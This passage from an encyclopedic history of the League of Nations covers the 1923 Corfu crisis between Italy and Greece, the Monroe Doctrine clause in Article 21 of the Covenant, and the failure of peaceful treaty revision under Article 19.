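Tellini had been working for the Conference, so it could reasonably ask for redress. Italy's attack on Corfu four days after the murders was a different matter, because one League member had used force against another. According to Finney's thesis *The Relations between the Entente Powers and Greece, 1923-6* (1993), which is based on British, French and Italian documents, British foreign secretary Lord Curzon accepted that the Conference could examine the murders but thought it had "no title to investigate" the wider problem, which belonged to the League. The settlement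 later merged the two questions by requiring Greece to make amends for the murders before Italy would end the occupation.

### The ultimatum and the bombardment

On the evening of 29 August, Italy gave Greece 24 hours to accept seven demands. Greece agreed in substance to an apology, a funeral service, a naval salute and military honours for the dead. It refused to let the Italian military attaché supervise the inquiry, to promise death sentences for the killers, or to pay 50 million lire, then worth about half a million pounds. It also offered to submit the whole matter to the League and accept whatever the League suggested. Some critics later claimed that the League had provoked Italy's refusal. In *Speeches Regarding the Work of the League of Nations*, Cecil (1923) answered that Italy had refused on 30 August, before the League had done anything.

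The Italian fleet reached Corfu on the afternoon of 31 August and gave the Greek authorities too little time to consult Athens. The islanders did not resist, but the fleet shelled the citadel, where refugees from Armenia and Asia Minor had taken shelter. Finney counts 16 dead, while New Histories (2011), a student history magazine, says at least 15. In a note printed in the League of Nations' *Official Journal* (1923), Antonio Salandra, Italy's delegate on the Council, blamed the Greek commandant for not moving the refugees into the fortress's underground chambers. But Italian intelligence had already reported that there were refugees in the citadel, and Italy's navy minister later criticised the bombardment.

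Italy could move so fast because its navy had prepared. An Italian naval officer wrote in his memoirs that the navy had made plans that summer to seize Corfu if Greece protested against the annexation of the Dodecanese, Aegean islands that Italy already occupied. Most historians accept his account, though he may not be entirely reliable. The murders gave Mussolini a different reason to use the plan. Italian anger over them was real, but he had also been looking for a striking success abroad.

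### Greece appeals and Italy objects

Nikolaos Politis presented the Greek case to the Council on 1 September under Articles 12 and 15. Article 12 required members to submit any dispute "likely to lead to a rupture" to arbitration or to the Council before they went to war. Once a party invoked Article 15, the Council had to take up the dispute.

Sanctions under Article 16 applied only if a member had gone to war, and Italy called its occupation peaceful and temporary. Politis answered that an attacker could not decide what to call its own act, but Greece also used the legal doubt to avoid asking for sanctions.

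Salandra denied that the Council had competence over the dispute. He argued that Italy's honour was at stake, that it had committed no act of war, and that the Conference was already dealing with the case. On 3 September Mussolini authorised him to threaten that Italy would leave the League. Cecil, Britain's representative on the Council, responded by having Articles 10, 12 and 15 read aloud. According to TIME's *GRECO-ITALIAN*, he also reminded the other members that these articles were part of the peace treaties. If members disregarded them, Italy's gains under those treaties would also be less secure.

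Greece had meanwhile weakened its own case. On 2 September it answered a protest from the Conference by promising whatever reparation the Conference thought fair if an inquiry proved Greek responsibility. This angered Politis, who was arguing at Geneva that the League should handle the dispute. His government presumably did not want to offend anyone who might help get the Italians off the island.

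### The Council's terms go to Paris

On 6 September Cecil gave the Council a list of possible terms, which combined the demands Greece had already accepted with offers Politis had made two days earlier, including a deposit of 50 million lire in a Swiss bank. Salandra objected that sending the list to the Conference would amount to the Council claiming competence. The Council therefore sent a bland acknowledgement of the Conference's latest note and enclosed the minutes of its meeting, which contained the list.

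The Conference debated for almost eight hours the next day and adopted terms very close to Cecil's. The table compares these terms with Italy's ultimatum and with what happened.

| Subject | Italy's ultimatum, 29 August | Conference's terms, 7 September | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | To Italy | To the Allied representatives in Athens | Greece apologises |
| Naval salute | To the Italian flag | To the flags of the Allied powers | Greek ships salute Italian, British and French vessels on 19 September |
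| Inquiry | Under the Italian military attaché | British, French and Italian delegates with a Japanese president | The commission cannot identify the killers |
| Punishment | Death for the guilty | "Exemplary punishment" | The commission has no culprits to name |
| Money | 50 million lire | The Permanent Court sets the sum, up to 50 million lire | Greece pays 50 million lire without a Court ruling |

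These terms protected Greek sovereignty better than the ultimatum had, and Greece accepted them on 9 September. Italy also accepted them, but said it would stay in Corfu until Greece had carried them out in full.

### Why Britain and France accepted the transfer

The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, had reasons to keep the dispute away from the Council. French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in January 1923 to enforce the payment of reparations. Poincaré wanted Italian support there, and his officials feared that if the League judged Italy over Corfu, it could next judge France over the Ruhr. A *New Republic* article of 19 September, reprinted in a U.S. Naval Institute digest of press comment, said France feared a precedent that Britain could use on Germany's behalf.

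France also wanted Mussolini to show restraint towards Yugoslavia, a French partner, in a quarrel over the Adriatic port of Fiume. But Yugoslavia and its allies were among the small states defending the League's authority. Through the Conference, Poincaré could satisfy Italy without asking the Council to rule that it lacked jurisdiction.

Britain at first supported the League. On 1 September Curzon told Cecil that he wanted to back it in the first appeal it had received from a small state against a great power. The government then asked its departments what sanctions against Italy would involve. The Treasury warned that applying Article 16 literally would in effect create a state of war. The Admiralty doubted that its limited forces in the Mediterranean could blockade Italy, and sanctions might not work without France and the United States. For the same reasons the government rejected Cecil's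 suggestion of 6 September that it gather the fleet at Malta as a warning.

The burden of enforcement and Curzon's wish to preserve the entente with France both helped make Cecil's compromise attractive. Cecil had written on 4 September that he was "quite ready" to save Mussolini's face if Italy left Corfu and the indemnity was reasonable.

### How Greece came to pay

Britain's one remaining way to put pressure on Italy was to stop discouraging a debate in the League Assembly. On 11 September Curzon authorised Lord Crewe, the British ambassador in Paris, to use this threat. Two days later Avezzana, the Italian ambassador there, agreed that Italy would leave Corfu by 27 September.

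In return, the Conference accepted a formula that Avezzana had drafted. Italy would receive the full 50 million lire unless the inquiry established that the Greek government had not been negligent in hunting the killers. An inconclusive report would therefore count against Greece. The British Foreign Office did not realize this at first, and nobody told its representative on the commission of inquiry, Major Harenc.

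The commission began work on 17 September. Three of its four members thought Greece had done all it could, apart from a few minor mistakes. The Italian, Colonel Beaud, threatened to resign if they reported this. Harenc agreed to a weaker text, which said that the Greek investigation was "open to the reproach of negligence" in some respects but that only one member held Greece culpable. He believed the ambassadors would still read the text as clearing Greece.

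On 25 September Avezzana argued that the report did not prove Greece's innocence and demanded the money. France supported him. Curzon had just told Crewe that awarding the full sum on a preliminary report would be "a bribe" to make Italy keep its promise to leave. But Britain would bear the blame for a longer occupation if it refused, so Crewe gave in the next day. The Italian forces then left Corfu.

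Greece protested but agreed to pay on 29 September. Century Ireland's *Greek anger at handover of 50m lire to force Mussolini’s evacuation of Corfu* reports that the payment went through the Swiss National Bank, while the Greek government was borrowing to house large numbers of refugees. The commission finished its final report on 30 September, after the Conference had already made the award. The report found some Greek negligence, including a failure to warn Tellini about anti-Italian feeling in the area.

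### What the jurists decided

The settlement left open whether Italy had been right to deny the Council's competence. Cecil and the Swedish delegate, Hjalmar Branting, wanted the Permanent Court to advise on this and other legal questions raised by the crisis. Salandra and the French delegate, Gabriel Hanotaux, objected that some of the questions were political and that the Court's prestige would make its opinion hard to overrule. In *Opinion of Commission of Jurists on Janina-Corfu Affair* (1924), the American international lawyer Quincy Wright suspected that much of this was a pretext for Italy and France, which did not want an authoritative judgment on the occupations of Corfu and the Ruhr.

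At Japan's suggestion, the Council chose a special commission instead. According to the League of Nations (1924), its ten members were the head of the Secretariat's legal section and nine jurists, each picked by a different Council government. Cecil had warned that people tend to think governments choose the members of such bodies for the opinions they are likely to give. The jurists met at Geneva from 18 to 24 January 1924 and answered five questions in the abstract, without ruling on Italy's conduct.

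Three questions concerned competence:

- Must the Council first decide whether a dispute is really likely to lead to a rupture? The jurists said no.
- Must it suspend its inquiry if the parties have agreed to seek a settlement elsewhere? It must refuse a case that is already before arbitrators or a court. If the parties have agreed on some other channel, it may send the case back there.
- Is domestic jurisdiction the only subject-matter objection that can stop an inquiry? The jurists said yes.

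Together these answers rejected Salandra's main argument and meant that a great power could not keep a dispute from the Council by claiming that its honour was at stake or that the matter concerned the peace treaties.

The second answer still allowed what had happened in 1923, since both parties had accepted the Conference's terms. But Greece consented while Italian troops occupied its territory, which weakens the usual case for letting states choose their own forum by agreement. Italy also had more choice than Greece. It sat on both bodies and could reject the League Council, where small states had votes, because Britain and France would not force it to stay there. The text of the Covenant does not contain this kind of privilege. Italy helped to judge its own claim at the Conference in Paris, whereas Article 15 would have excluded its vote at Geneva.

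The fourth question was whether a member could use coercion "not meant to constitute acts of war" before going to the Council or to arbitration. The jurists replied that such measures "may or may not be consistent" with the Covenant, and that the Council should decide in each case whether to recommend continuing or withdrawing them.

Even the jurists read this differently. Wright took it to mean that the Council could judge whether the coercion was legitimate. Charles de Visscher, the Belgian member, told him that the Covenant already banned all forcible coercion, so the Council could consider only whether ending it would help settle the original dispute. De Visscher added that such measures had often stopped short of war only because the victim was too weak to fight back. He argued that an act that would start a war if used against a great power was legally the start of a war against any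 state. His reading fits sovereign equality much better, because otherwise it would be lawful to attack a state that was too weak to fight back.

The last answer held that a state was responsible for a political crime against foreigners only if it had neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime or catch the criminal, though it owed foreign officials special vigilance. Under this rule, the unsolved murders did not by themselves make Greece liable. The final report's findings might have justified some payment, but nobody asked the Court to determine the amount.

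The Council approved the answers unanimously on 13 March 1924, although Sweden and Uruguay wanted a clearer answer on coercion. The Assembly did not debate them that year. In 1925 it invited governments to comment, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Interprétation du Pacte de la Société des Nations* (1926) described the answers on coercion and political crimes as the least precise.

### Cecil's defence and the case against the settlement

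Cecil defended the outcome before the Imperial Conference in London on 11 October 1923. He said the Council's first duty was to promote a settlement, and that once the parties had agreed on another way to reach one, it had to help them. He credited opinion at Geneva with much of the "very rapid pacific solution". He also admitted that Italy's action would not have been unusual before the Covenant. In the 1860s Britain had bombarded and burned the Japanese town of Kagoshima over the murder of a British subject.

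He had a good case on speed and on the evacuation. The occupation lasted four weeks, and there are signs that Mussolini wanted to keep the island, including Italian stamps already overprinted "Corfu". Cecil's list shaped the terms of 7 September, and Italy set a date for leaving while Britain was threatening a debate in the Assembly. But the League had influence only while Britain and France were willing to use it. Lyons (1966), in *The Corfu Incident of 1923*, summarises the historian James Barros as concluding that international organisations are as strong as the major powers want them to be.

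The payment is much harder to defend. Cecil had asked on 4 September for a reasonable indemnity, but Greece paid the full 50 million lire that Italy had originally demanded. The ambassadors awarded this maximum without finding that the faults in the Greek investigation justified it. The Spectator (1944) later wrote that Greece had paid "without a shred of justification", which overlooks those faults. The ambassadors' terms did not require Italy to pay compensation for the people it had killed in Corfu.

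The League's Secretary-General, Sir Eric Drummond, wrote on 14 September that a powerful state had defied the Covenant "with impunity, some might even say with an increase of prestige". In October, Mussolini told the French ambassador that he did not see how a great power could submit to a collection of small states. His remark shows that the crisis had not made him respect the League, but it does not prove that Corfu led to his invasion of Ethiopia twelve years later.

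Greece tried something similar in October 1925, when its troops entered Bulgaria after a shooting on the border. The Council told them to withdraw, this time with the support of Britain, France and Italy. Greece complied and paid Bulgaria £45,000 in compensation. New Histories objects that the League punished Greece both as victim and as aggressor. The Council handled the 1925 dispute soundly, but it had not treated Italy the same way in 1923.

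## The Monroe Doctrine clause in Article 21

Under Article 21 of the League Covenant, nothing in the Covenant affected the validity of "regional understandings like the Monroe doctrine". President Wilson had asked for the clause in 1919 to help get the peace treaty through the Senate, but the United States never joined the League. The clause gave the United States support in the Covenant that Italy lacked when it kept the Corfu dispute away from the League Council in 1923. Its wording is weaker than an exemption for the United States, however, and the League did act in two South American conflicts.

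### What the doctrine had become

In December 1823, President James Monroe told Congress that the United States would regard new European colonies in the Americas, or any attempt to extend European political systems there, as a danger to itself. A French army had just restored absolute monarchy in Spain, and Monroe feared that the continental powers would next help Spain recover its American colonies. He also promised to leave existing colonies alone and to stay out of Europe's own wars.

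Later presidents turned this warning to Europe into a claim that the United States could supervise its neighbours. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts in 1902–03. Theodore Roosevelt then announced that the United States might have to intervene in Latin American countries that failed to keep order or pay their debts, so that Europeans would have no reason to. By 1919 American marines were occupying Haiti and the Dominican Republic. In *Der Ort der Karibik und Zentralamerikas in der Welt*, Fischer considers the most important change in the region during the First World War to be the growth of American intervention, which the doctrine served to justify.

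The doctrine was one government's policy and was not part of any treaty. *The Monroe Doctrine and the League Covenant* (1936) quotes Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, who said in 1914 that nobody had ever claimed Monroe was declaring a rule of international law.

### Why Wilson needed the clause

The first draft of the Covenant, published in February 1919, did not mention the Monroe Doctrine, and Wilson at first thought it did not need to. According to the New Zealand Herald's *League of the Nations* (1919), he told members of Congress that the League would extend the doctrine to the whole world. This did not reassure senators who valued the doctrine because it applied to one part of the world and left the United States to decide what it meant.

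In early March, 39 Republican senators and senators-elect, more than the third of the Senate needed to block a treaty, declared that they could not accept the League in the form proposed. Wilson later said, at a White House meeting recorded in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919), that the criticisms concerned the missing reference to the Monroe Doctrine, domestic policy, the right to leave the League, and the power of Congress over war and peace. He said the commission in Paris had then accepted every American suggestion.

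The Auckland Star reported in late March that the draft Covenant sent to the drafting committee still lacked the American amendment on the Monroe Doctrine. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, was withholding his support while he sought assurances about American naval building. Wilson presented the amendment on 10 April, after his adviser Edward House and Lord Robert Cecil had reached an understanding about the British and American navies.

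### The French and Chinese objections

Florence Wilson's documentary history traces the argument that followed. The American delegation first proposed the clause as an amendment to Article 10, in which members promised to preserve one another's territory and independence against external aggression. It later moved the clause to Article 20, which cancelled understandings between members that were inconsistent with the Covenant. The clause finally became a separate article.

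The French delegates objected that no other provision singled out one country's policy, and then asked what the policy was. They feared that the doctrine would keep American troops out of Europe as well as European troops out of America. The first amendment they proposed would have accepted doctrines like Monroe's only as far as they did not prevent members from meeting their obligations under the Covenant. A second version accepted regional arrangements as far as they helped to keep the peace. President Wilson and the British opposed both because any such condition would suggest that the doctrine and the Covenant might conflict.

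Wellington Koo, the Chinese delegate, was willing to recognise the American doctrine, but he told an American legal adviser that the wording should not cover "the so-called Japanese Monroe Doctrine". In 1917 the United States had itself acknowledged that Japan had special interests in China. Koo proposed that Article 21 protect only understandings that were compatible with the Covenant and intended to keep the peace. The commission rejected this, but at his delegation's request it added "or understandings" to the list of things that Article 20 cancelled, which gave China some protection against a Japanese claim.

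Honduras tried to settle the doctrine's meaning at the full conference on 28 April. Its delegation proposed defining it as a guarantee that every American republic was independent and that "no nation" could conquer its territory or intervene in its government. This wording would have covered the United States. The conference adopted the Covenant without the definition.

Cecil defended the clause. The Spectator (1919) reported that he thought it did not weaken the Covenant's general purpose, and that it would have been a misfortune if many Americans had secretly opposed what their government accepted. He also argued, according to the Auckland Star, that the United States had only ever applied the doctrine to keep European politics out of America. His point about American consent was sensible, but in describing the doctrine he left out the US marines in Haiti and the Dominican Republic.

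### Lodge's stronger version

The clause did not satisfy the Senate. *Letter of the Honorable Elihu Root to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge* called it "erroneous in its description of the doctrine and ambiguous in meaning". Lodge, who led the Republican majority and chaired the foreign relations committee, drafted a reservation that removed the ambiguity. Under it, the United States would not submit to arbitration, or to inquiry by the Council or Assembly, any question that in its own judgment related to the doctrine. The doctrine was "to be interpreted by the United States alone" and lay wholly outside the League's jurisdiction.

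Lodge's reservation went much further than Article 21. Under the Covenant, the Council decided even whether a dispute was a domestic matter, whereas the reservation would have let the United States decide for itself what the Monroe Doctrine covered, much as Russia had claimed to judge its own treaty obligations in 1870. The milder reservations that Wilson's supporters introduced with his approval also included one on the doctrine.

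On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with Lodge's reservations by 55 votes to 39. Wilson had urged his supporters to vote against it in that form. A second vote, on 19 March 1920, produced a majority of 49 to 35, seven votes short of the two-thirds needed. When the United States made a separate peace with Germany in 1921, it specified that neither the Covenant nor any League action would bind it without its express consent, as the Office of the Historian notes. The League's members kept the Monroe Doctrine clause, which they had accepted to bring in the United States, even though it never joined.

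### Exemption or compatibility

The question of whether Article 21 exempted the Americas from the Covenant would have mattered most if the United States had joined the League. Suppose it had then sent troops into Honduras to protect American investors, and Honduras had complained under Article 15. If the clause was an exemption, the American delegate could have denied the Council's right to hear the case. If it only declared the Monroe Doctrine compatible with the Covenant, the Council would have heard the case without counting the American vote.

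The English text gives some support to an exemption, because the words "Nothing in this Covenant" cover every article, including Articles 10 and 15. Supporters of this reading could add that the drafters had rejected limiting words proposed by France and China.

The equally authentic French text favours reading the clause as a statement of compatibility, since it provided that regional understandings like the doctrine were not considered incompatible with any provision of the Covenant. The English word "validity" also weakens the case for an exemption, because preserving an engagement's validity only leaves it with the legal force it already had. The doctrine had never bound other states, so the clause gave the United States no new right against them.

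President Wilson's explanation is probably the best evidence of what the clause meant. On 11 April 1919 he told the commission that if anything in the doctrine was inconsistent with the Covenant, "the Covenant takes precedence". His reasons were that the Covenant was later and that it contained definite obligations that the United States could not explain away. As a concession to the Senate, he refused to write this precedence into the article, but he told the other delegates that the omission did not change their rights.

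American lawyers also wrote actual exemptions for the Monroe Doctrine. A 1928 arbitration treaty between the United States and France expressly excluded disputes that depended on or involved the doctrine, and the United States used similar terms with Germany, Italy and others that year. The table compares these texts.

| Text | Effect on the doctrine | Who decides what the doctrine covers |
|---|---|---|
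| Article 21, English version | The Covenant does not affect its validity | Not specified |
| Article 21, French version | It is not considered incompatible with the Covenant | Not specified |
| First French amendment, rejected in 1919 | It is compatible as far as it does not prevent members from meeting their obligations | Not specified |
| Lodge reservation, 1919–20 | Questions about it are outside the League's jurisdiction | The United States alone |
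| Franco-American arbitration treaty, 1928 | Disputes involving it are excluded from arbitration | Not specified |

The label "regional understanding" was a separate problem, since an understanding normally needs at least two parties. The French jurist Georges Scelle thought that likening the doctrine to an arbitration treaty because its aims were peaceful added to the confusion and the deception. In 1928 the Argentine delegate, José María Cantilo, protested at Geneva that the other American nations had never explicitly approved the doctrine. People in the lobbies called his protest a slap in the face for the United States, according to *International Peace Discussions*, a press report.

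Cantilo was right about the lack of a treaty, but Latin American governments had not all rejected the doctrine. *The Monroe Doctrine and the League Covenant* lists four congresses of American states between 1826 and 1865 that approved it. In 1921 Brazil and Cuba opposed a Czechoslovak amendment to Article 21. The Brazilian delegate, Fernandes, argued that the Covenant recognised the doctrine only to the extent that the American states agreed on it. His reading made the clause respectable by giving the other republics a say in its meaning, which Lodge had wanted to prevent.

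### Costa Rica asks for a definition and Mexico refuses to recognise one

Costa Rica left the League at the end of 1926, and in March 1928 the Council invited it to return. In its reply that July, Costa Rica acknowledged that it had benefited from Monroe's declaration at important moments but asked how the League interpreted the doctrine.

Time's *The League of Nations Embarrassed Council* describes the question as unwelcome. The reply of 1 September went out in the name of the Finnish foreign minister, Hjalmar Procopé, who was president of the Council that month because the office rotated alphabetically. He explained that defining the engagements covered by Article 21 might restrict or enlarge their scope, and that such a definition "only concerns the States having accepted inter se engagements of this kind". He added that the article could not give such engagements a validity they had not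 had before.

The Council avoided offending the United States without accepting Lodge's claim. It left interpretation to the states that had made an agreement among themselves, but no such agreement existed for the Monroe Doctrine. The Council told Costa Rica that Article 21 had not enlarged the doctrine but did not say what it thought the doctrine allowed, and Costa Rica did not rejoin the League.

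Mexico had never been a member of the League because the founders did not invite it in 1919. The French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, later called this a "lamentable error", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Manchurian Crisis* (1931). Mexican critics saw little reason to join. *México y la Sociedad de las Naciones* (Revista de la Universidad de México, 1931) complained that Article 21 treated the Monroe Doctrine as a kind of regional alliance and left its interpretation up to the United States. It added that the guarantee in Article 10 did not bind the United States, which was not a member.

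When Mexico joined the League in September 1931, it declared that it had never recognised the regional understanding mentioned in Article 21. This made it harder to describe the doctrine as something the region had agreed on, since one of the largest countries in Latin America had formally denied being part of any such agreement. Mexico did not ask to be released from any obligation, and its declaration did not change any other member's obligations.

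### Where the League could act

The League's first test in the region was discouraging. Panama and Costa Rica, both League members, fought over their border in early 1921. According to the Harvard Crimson editorial *The League and the Doctrine*, Panama faced contradictory instructions, because the Covenant required it to take the dispute to the League and the Monroe Doctrine forbade it to use foreign arbitrators. The United States settled the matter by pressing Panama to accept an earlier award by an American chief justice.

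The League was more active when Bolivia and Paraguay clashed in December 1928 over the Chaco, a dry lowland that both claimed. The Council, meeting at Lugano, telegraphed both governments on 11 December to remind them of their promise to settle disputes peacefully. Hansard (1928) prints the correspondence. Paraguay replied that it had asked for a commission under a 1923 treaty between American states and that Bolivia had refused. Bolivia accused Paraguay of aggression and said it had to take defensive measures. The Council answered that Article 12 required both governments to use some form of peaceful procedure, and warned them to keep their troops from coming into contact.

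In the House of Commons on 17 December, a member asked Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, whether the League had any jurisdiction in America given the Monroe Doctrine. Chamberlain replied, "Yes, Sir," because the Covenant obliged the Council to offer its help and contained no exception. When the same member asked whether the United States could veto the proceedings, Chamberlain discouraged such questions and said he was certain that nothing the League did would offend the United States.

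A conference of American states in Washington took over the mediation, but full-scale war began in 1932. The League sent its own commission in 1933, after mediators from the Americas had failed. Bolivia accepted the terms the Assembly proposed in November 1934, but Paraguay refused them and announced its withdrawal from the League in February 1935. The fighting stopped in June 1935 after mediation by several American governments, including the United States. By then the war had killed perhaps 100,000 people.

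The League did better at Leticia, a Colombian port on the Amazon that armed Peruvians seized in September 1932. Colombia invoked Article 15, and in March 1933 the Council adopted a report in its favour without counting the parties' votes. Peru rejected the report but changed course after its president was assassinated and a new government took office. A League commission that included an American officer then governed Leticia for a year before returning it to Colombia. *The Monroe Doctrine and the League Covenant* cites American acceptance of this solution as evidence that the doctrine did not exclude the League.

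These cases show that the League could act in South America. Its failure in the Chaco had more to do with two governments that wanted to fight, and with competing mediators, than with Article 21. But neither case required the League to oppose the United States. Haiti had been a member since June 1920, yet the Council never took up the American occupation of its territory, which American power protected more than Article 21 did. Article 17 would have let the Council invite the United States, as a non-member, to accept the Covenant's obligations for such a dispute, but no government was willing to press for this.

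### Britain and Japan make similar claims

Other powers found the doctrine useful as a model. During negotiations for the Pact of Paris (Kellogg–Briand Pact) of 1928, Chamberlain told the United States in a note of 19 May that the welfare of "certain regions of the world" was vital to British peace and safety. Britain would treat their defence as self-defence and would not tolerate interference there. He did not name the regions, though most readers thought of Egypt and the Suez Canal. He also observed that the United States had comparable interests.

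The legal effect of the note was doubtful because the pact's text contained no such exception. *The Monroe Doctrine and the League Covenant* argues, about similar American statements, that a government cannot infer consent to its reservation merely from the other parties' silence. The Soviet Union rejected the British reservation when it joined the pact. Chamberlain's claim was nevertheless broader than Article 21 in one respect, since Britain alone would decide which regions the claim covered.

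Japan came closest to doing what Koo had feared. In April 1934, a year after Japan gave notice of leaving the League, a foreign ministry spokesman, Amau Eiji, claimed that Japan had a special responsibility for keeping the peace in East Asia. He said Japan would oppose any Chinese attempt to use other countries against it, including by obtaining foreign aircraft, military advisers or politically motivated loans. Japan also objected to joint technical or financial aid that had political effects, at a time when the League was running a technical aid programme in China.

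The comparison with Monroe had some basis, because Japan and the United States both claimed to be keeping outsiders away from weaker neighbours. But Japan had promised in a treaty of 1922 to respect China's independence, and it was occupying Manchuria while claiming to protect the region. The United States replied on 29 April that no country could impose its will without the consent of others whose rights and legitimate interests were involved. American interventions in the Caribbean made this objection awkward, but the United States was already retreating from Theodore Roosevelt's version of the doctrine, and its last marines left Haiti that August.

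## Article 19 and the failure of peaceful treaty revision

Article 19 of the Covenant allowed the League Assembly to advise members to reconsider treaties that had "become inapplicable", or to consider international conditions that might endanger peace. The Assembly could not change a treaty itself, and it never gave advice under this article. Governments revised several major treaties between the wars, but they did so outside Article 19 and often at the expense of states that had no part in the decision.

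### One clause becomes two

President Wilson at first planned to guarantee borders and provide for changing them in the same clause. An early text, *Draft Covenant*, has the powers guarantee one another's independence and territory, but allows "territorial readjustments" that might later become necessary under the principle of self-determination. In Wilson's version, three-quarters of the delegates could also call for a change that served the welfare of the people concerned, if those people agreed.

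Wilson's advisers had doubts. David Hunter Miller, a lawyer with the American delegation, warned that the clause would make agitation over borders legitimate throughout eastern Europe. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, objected to the guarantee itself. In *The Peace Negotiations*, he argued for a negative version, in which each state would promise only to leave the others' territory alone. A British draft of January 1919 let the League recommend a new border. If the state concerned refused, the other members would no longer have to defend the disputed land, whereas Article 19 attached no penalty to refusal.

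The draft that the League commission took up in February kept the guarantee and dropped the readjustments. According to Florence Wilson's history, Lord Robert Cecil tried to weaken the guarantee by removing the promise to "preserve" members' territory against external aggression, but the commission refused. The British delegation then proposed a separate article on revising treaties, and President Wilson reworded it.

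Article 19 was much weaker than the guarantee, now Article 10. The guarantee bound every member, but Article 19 provided only that the Assembly "may from time to time advise" reconsideration. The Assembly did not have to take up a request, and nobody had to follow its advice.

Article 10 prohibited only external aggression, so states could still change a border by agreement. Canada still wanted to delete it, partly because it seemed to oblige members to defend unjust borders. In 1923 Persia cast the only vote against an Assembly resolution to soften the article, which was enough to block it. Persia was not one of the war's victors, but it valued the guarantee because it was a weak state with powerful neighbours.

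### Bolivia's request of 1920–21

Chile captured Bolivia's coast in a war that began in 1879, and Bolivia ceded it in a treaty of 1904. In return, Chile paid £300,000, built a railway from the port of Arica to La Paz and granted Bolivia free transit to the sea. In November 1920 Bolivia asked the League to revise the treaty, which it said Chile had imposed by force. Peru made a similar request about its own treaty with Chile, but soon withdrew the request.

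The Assembly debated Bolivia's request in September 1921. According to *League and Treaties*, a press report from Geneva, the Chilean delegates argued that Article 19 did not apply because the treaty had already been carried out. They also protested against using the League to recover land that Bolivia had given up 17 years earlier. Their first argument would have excluded almost every transfer of territory from Article 19, because states usually hand over land soon after they sign a treaty.

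The Assembly referred the question to three jurists, who reported on 22 September. They found Bolivia's request out of order because only the states that had made a treaty could modify it. They added that a treaty became inapplicable when material or moral circumstances had changed so radically since its conclusion that nobody could reasonably apply it any longer. The Assembly could also give advice where international conditions endangered peace.

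The jurists were right about the Assembly's powers, and Bolivia could in principle have returned with a request for advice. But their definition did not cover Bolivia's main grievance, that it had signed under duress, because a treaty can be unjust from the start and still be workable. Chile offered direct talks, and Bolivia let the matter drop while reserving its right to raise it again, but it did not recover its coast.

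### China's motion of 1929

China made a more cautious attempt in 1925, when it invoked Article 19 against the "unequal treaties" that foreign governments had obtained since the 1840s. These treaties exempted those governments' citizens from Chinese courts and limited China's control over its tariffs. The Assembly replied that it hoped a coming conference of the interested powers would find a solution.

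In September 1929 the Chinese delegation asked the Assembly to appoint a committee to study how to make Article 19 effective. Its motion, printed in the New Zealand Government's *The League of Nations* (1930), a delegate's report on the session, named no treaty. In it, the delegation noted that the Assembly had not acted on the article in ten years and tactfully attributed this to a lack of "assistance and advice".

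Even this worried many governments. The British delegate agreed that the article was necessary but placed it among the League's "long period" developments. The Belgian delegate thought a committee superfluous because the Assembly had already discussed the question in 1921. Germany and Hungary, which wanted to revise their peace treaties, supported China and argued that Article 19 was the necessary complement to Article 10.

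A sub-committee met many times before it found an acceptable text. China did not get the committee it wanted, but the resolution confirmed that a member could, "on its own responsibility", ask the Assembly for advice about a particular treaty. The sub-committee's chairman said these words were meant to stress how grave that responsibility was. The applicant also had to give reasons why its case came within Article 19.

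New Zealand Government also describes how other delegates tried to limit the text further. The countries of the Little Entente, which had gained land from Hungary, said they accepted the resolution only because it added nothing to Article 19. Several South American states made similar declarations. The Chilean delegate said that only a complete change of circumstances could justify an application. The Peruvian delegate suggested that a state's refusal to follow the advice would be a threat of war, which would trigger the League's dispute procedures. The Belgian delegate replied that nobody could force a state to submit treaty revision to arbitration.

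China eventually ended the foreign privileges by negotiating with one government at a time. It recovered control of its tariffs between 1928 and 1930. Britain and the United States gave up their citizens' exemption from Chinese courts in January 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan.

### Why the holder of a treaty right could refuse

Article 19 had no voting rule, so on the usual reading the general unanimity rule applied. Some lawyers argued that the votes of the treaty's parties should not count, as in the Mosul case, or that the Assembly could give advice by majority because advice was merely a wish. The Assembly never had to settle the question, because no application reached a vote.

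Even if every delegation except Chile's had wanted to advise Chile in 1921 to reopen the treaty of 1904, Chile could have blocked the advice by voting no. If the Assembly had disregarded Chile's vote, one friendly government could still have blocked the resolution. And if every other government had agreed, Chile could have declined to follow the advice and kept the coast.

The voting rules for Article 19 helped Romania hold Transylvania against Hungary, just as they helped Britain keep its rights in China. But the great powers could also use armies, loans or a private conference to pursue revision outside Article 19. Germany and Hungary complained about their treaties for years but never made a formal application under the article, presumably because they expected to lose the vote.

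### How treaties changed in practice

Turkey escaped a peace treaty by winning a war. The Treaty of Sèvres, which the sultan's government signed in August 1920, took away most of the Ottoman Empire and left parts of Anatolia under foreign influence. Britain, France and Italy also agreed to support one another's special interests there, as the Office of the Historian notes. Turkish nationalists under Mustafa Kemal rejected the treaty and defeated the Greek army in 1922. The 1923 Treaty of Lausanne gave Turkey all of Anatolia and abolished foreigners' legal privileges, the kind of concession China was still requesting six years later. Greece lost the territory it had expected to keep, and Armenians and Kurds lost the prospect of their own states. Greece and Turkey agreed to a compulsory population exchange that uprooted more than 1.5 million people.

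Germany's reparations ended because it could no longer pay them, at least not in amounts its creditors were willing to enforce. President Herbert Hoover proposed a one-year suspension of payments in June 1931, during a banking crisis. At a conference in Lausanne in the summer of 1932, the creditors replaced decades of annual payments with a final sum of three billion marks. They made ratification depend on relief from their own war debts to the United States. The United States did not grant it, so the agreement never formally took effect, but Germany paid no more reparations under the old plan. The European creditors bore the cost, and American taxpayers later did too, as most of the debtors stopped paying the United States.

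In March 1933 Mussolini tried to give treaty revision a regular forum by proposing a pact in which Britain, France, Germany and Italy would accept the principle of revising the peace treaties and coordinate their policy on European questions. The draft would also have allowed Germany to rearm in stages if the disarmament conference failed. A few months earlier, the other three powers had promised Germany "equality of rights" in armaments within a system of security for all.

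Poland and the Little Entente protested that four governments could not dispose of other states' rights. Smaller states had made a similar complaint at Vienna in 1814. France, their ally, rewrote the Four-Power Pact so that it mentioned Article 19 only alongside Articles 10 and 16 and left all decisions to the League. The four governments signed this version in July 1933, but it never came into force. In October, Germany announced that it was leaving the League.

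### Montreux, the Rhineland and Munich

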